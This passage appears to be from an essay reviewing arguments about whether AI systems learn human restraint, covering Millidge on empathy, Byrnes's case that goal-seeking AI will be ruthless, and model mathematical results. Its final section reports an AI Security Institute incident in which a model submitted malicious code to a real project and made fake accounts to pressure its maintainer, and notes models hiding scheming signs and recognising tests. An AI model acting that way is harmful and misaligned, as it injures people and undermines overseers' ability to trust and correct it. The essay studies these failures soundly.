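Millidge also points out that rats will stop pressing a lever for food if pressing it gives another rat a painful shock, and that almost every species researchers have studied shows some empathy towards its own kind. He would expect this if empathy comes from the way mammals learn. But the same evidence would also fit an inborn drive that mammals inherited from a common ancestor.

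Another commenter noticed that the spread of reward might not produce kindness. A system that learns from others that chocolate is good may want the chocolate for itself and compete with Sally for it.

An AI system that stopped learning at the middle row would keep some reward for Sally's pleasure, but it would lose that reward if it went on learning from its own rewards. The effect would also be weaker if the system represented human experiences very differently from its own, as it might if it ran in a data centre and had no body. Millidge hopes the effect could give engineers a small amount of concern to strengthen through training, but he doesn't regard it as a secure way to make AI safe.

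### Imitating people or pursuing goals

Language models may have another source of restraint, because they learn from people, most of whom have some. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that an AI has two practical ways to achieve impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can aim for certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

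He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and so behave roughly like the non-ruthless people they imitate. A system that searches for whatever achieves its goal has no such restraint. If the goal is to make someone happy, the most effective plan may be to drug them by force. If the goal includes a penalty for lying, the system may learn only to avoid getting caught. Humans pursue goals too, but evolution gave them social drives, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

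Byrnes then argues that imitation can't lead to superintelligence, because a language model can't go far beyond what humans have already worked out. He concludes that developers will either invent a different kind of AI or change language models so that they pursue goals much more powerfully. He expects either result to be ruthless unless someone first figures out how to make it care.

Several readers objected that these are not the only options. One was fairly optimistic that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned to pursue goals, so that its existing values would influence what it learned next. People do this when they choose projects that fit their values and notice if the results don't. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning without human help needs some standard of success to keep it on track. He thought this standard would gradually outweigh any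 niceness the system had learned from people.

Another reader argued that pretending to care is hard to sustain. Someone who exploited friends whenever it was safe would end up with few friends, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than people watch each other. Byrnes answered that people find deception tiring mainly because they have social drives. He added that if developers trained an AI against every sign of scheming they found in its internal activity, they might teach it to hide the signs.

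The reader's point is stronger for an AI that developers can inspect than for one that can tell when they are watching. Byrnes's argument also applies more clearly to systems that learn only from a goal than to current language models, which combine imitation and goal-seeking. These models first learn to predict text, then go through reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this second stage adds little ability, but readers pointed out that it makes up a growing share of training.

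### Going beyond human data

Mathematics is a test of Byrnes's premise that language models can't go far beyond human knowledge. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts thought possible, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

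A model that only repeated what humans had worked out could not have done this. On multiplication, it would have repeated the experts' mistaken belief. Byrnes's premise is wrong as a general claim about what AI built by today's methods can discover.

In his replies to readers, Byrnes makes a narrower claim that these results don't settle. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they could not invent whole new fields and then build further fields on top of them, whereas humans in that position could, as they have done since the Stone Age. Solving famous problems is different, because mathematicians had already posed them and developed the surrounding fields.

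The results also make his argument depend more on its other half. If the models got this far through reinforcement learning, they are an early case of language models that get their power from pursuing goals, and Byrnes would expect them to become more ruthless. If they got this far mainly through imitation, imitation can take an AI much further than he thought without making it ruthless. We can't tell from the proofs which is true.

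Byrnes said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and it was not ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a model's written reasoning became unrecognisable as any language and the model still behaved well. He might feel confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the original imitator would almost never have found. The mathematics may be an example of the third case, but it would count against his view only if the models that produced it also behaved well.

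### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, shows how far a model's judgment and conduct can differ. The institute described the test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says nobody was harmed.

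The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. The model attacked just as often after learning that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which suggests that its reason for attacking was not a belief that the target was fictional. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful.

The fake accounts suggest that the model had some grasp of how people respond to social pressure, and it used this against the maintainer. Its answers suggest that it could also recognise harm, but at least in this situation, recognising harm did not reliably lead it to avoid harm. One would expect this pattern from a system that understands people without caring about them.

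Alternatively, the model may not have believed that the target was real. It may also have failed to use its knowledge during the task, as Llama-3.1-8B did when it correctly identified a shopper as unaware of the mould but predicted her actions as if she knew. If so, a reminder of the likely harm just before each step should reduce the attacks. If the attacks continued at the same rate, a lack of concern would be the better explanation.

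The model's training included more than imitation, so the case doesn't show that imitation fails to pass on human restraint. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, perhaps because better training had given them more restraint. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.
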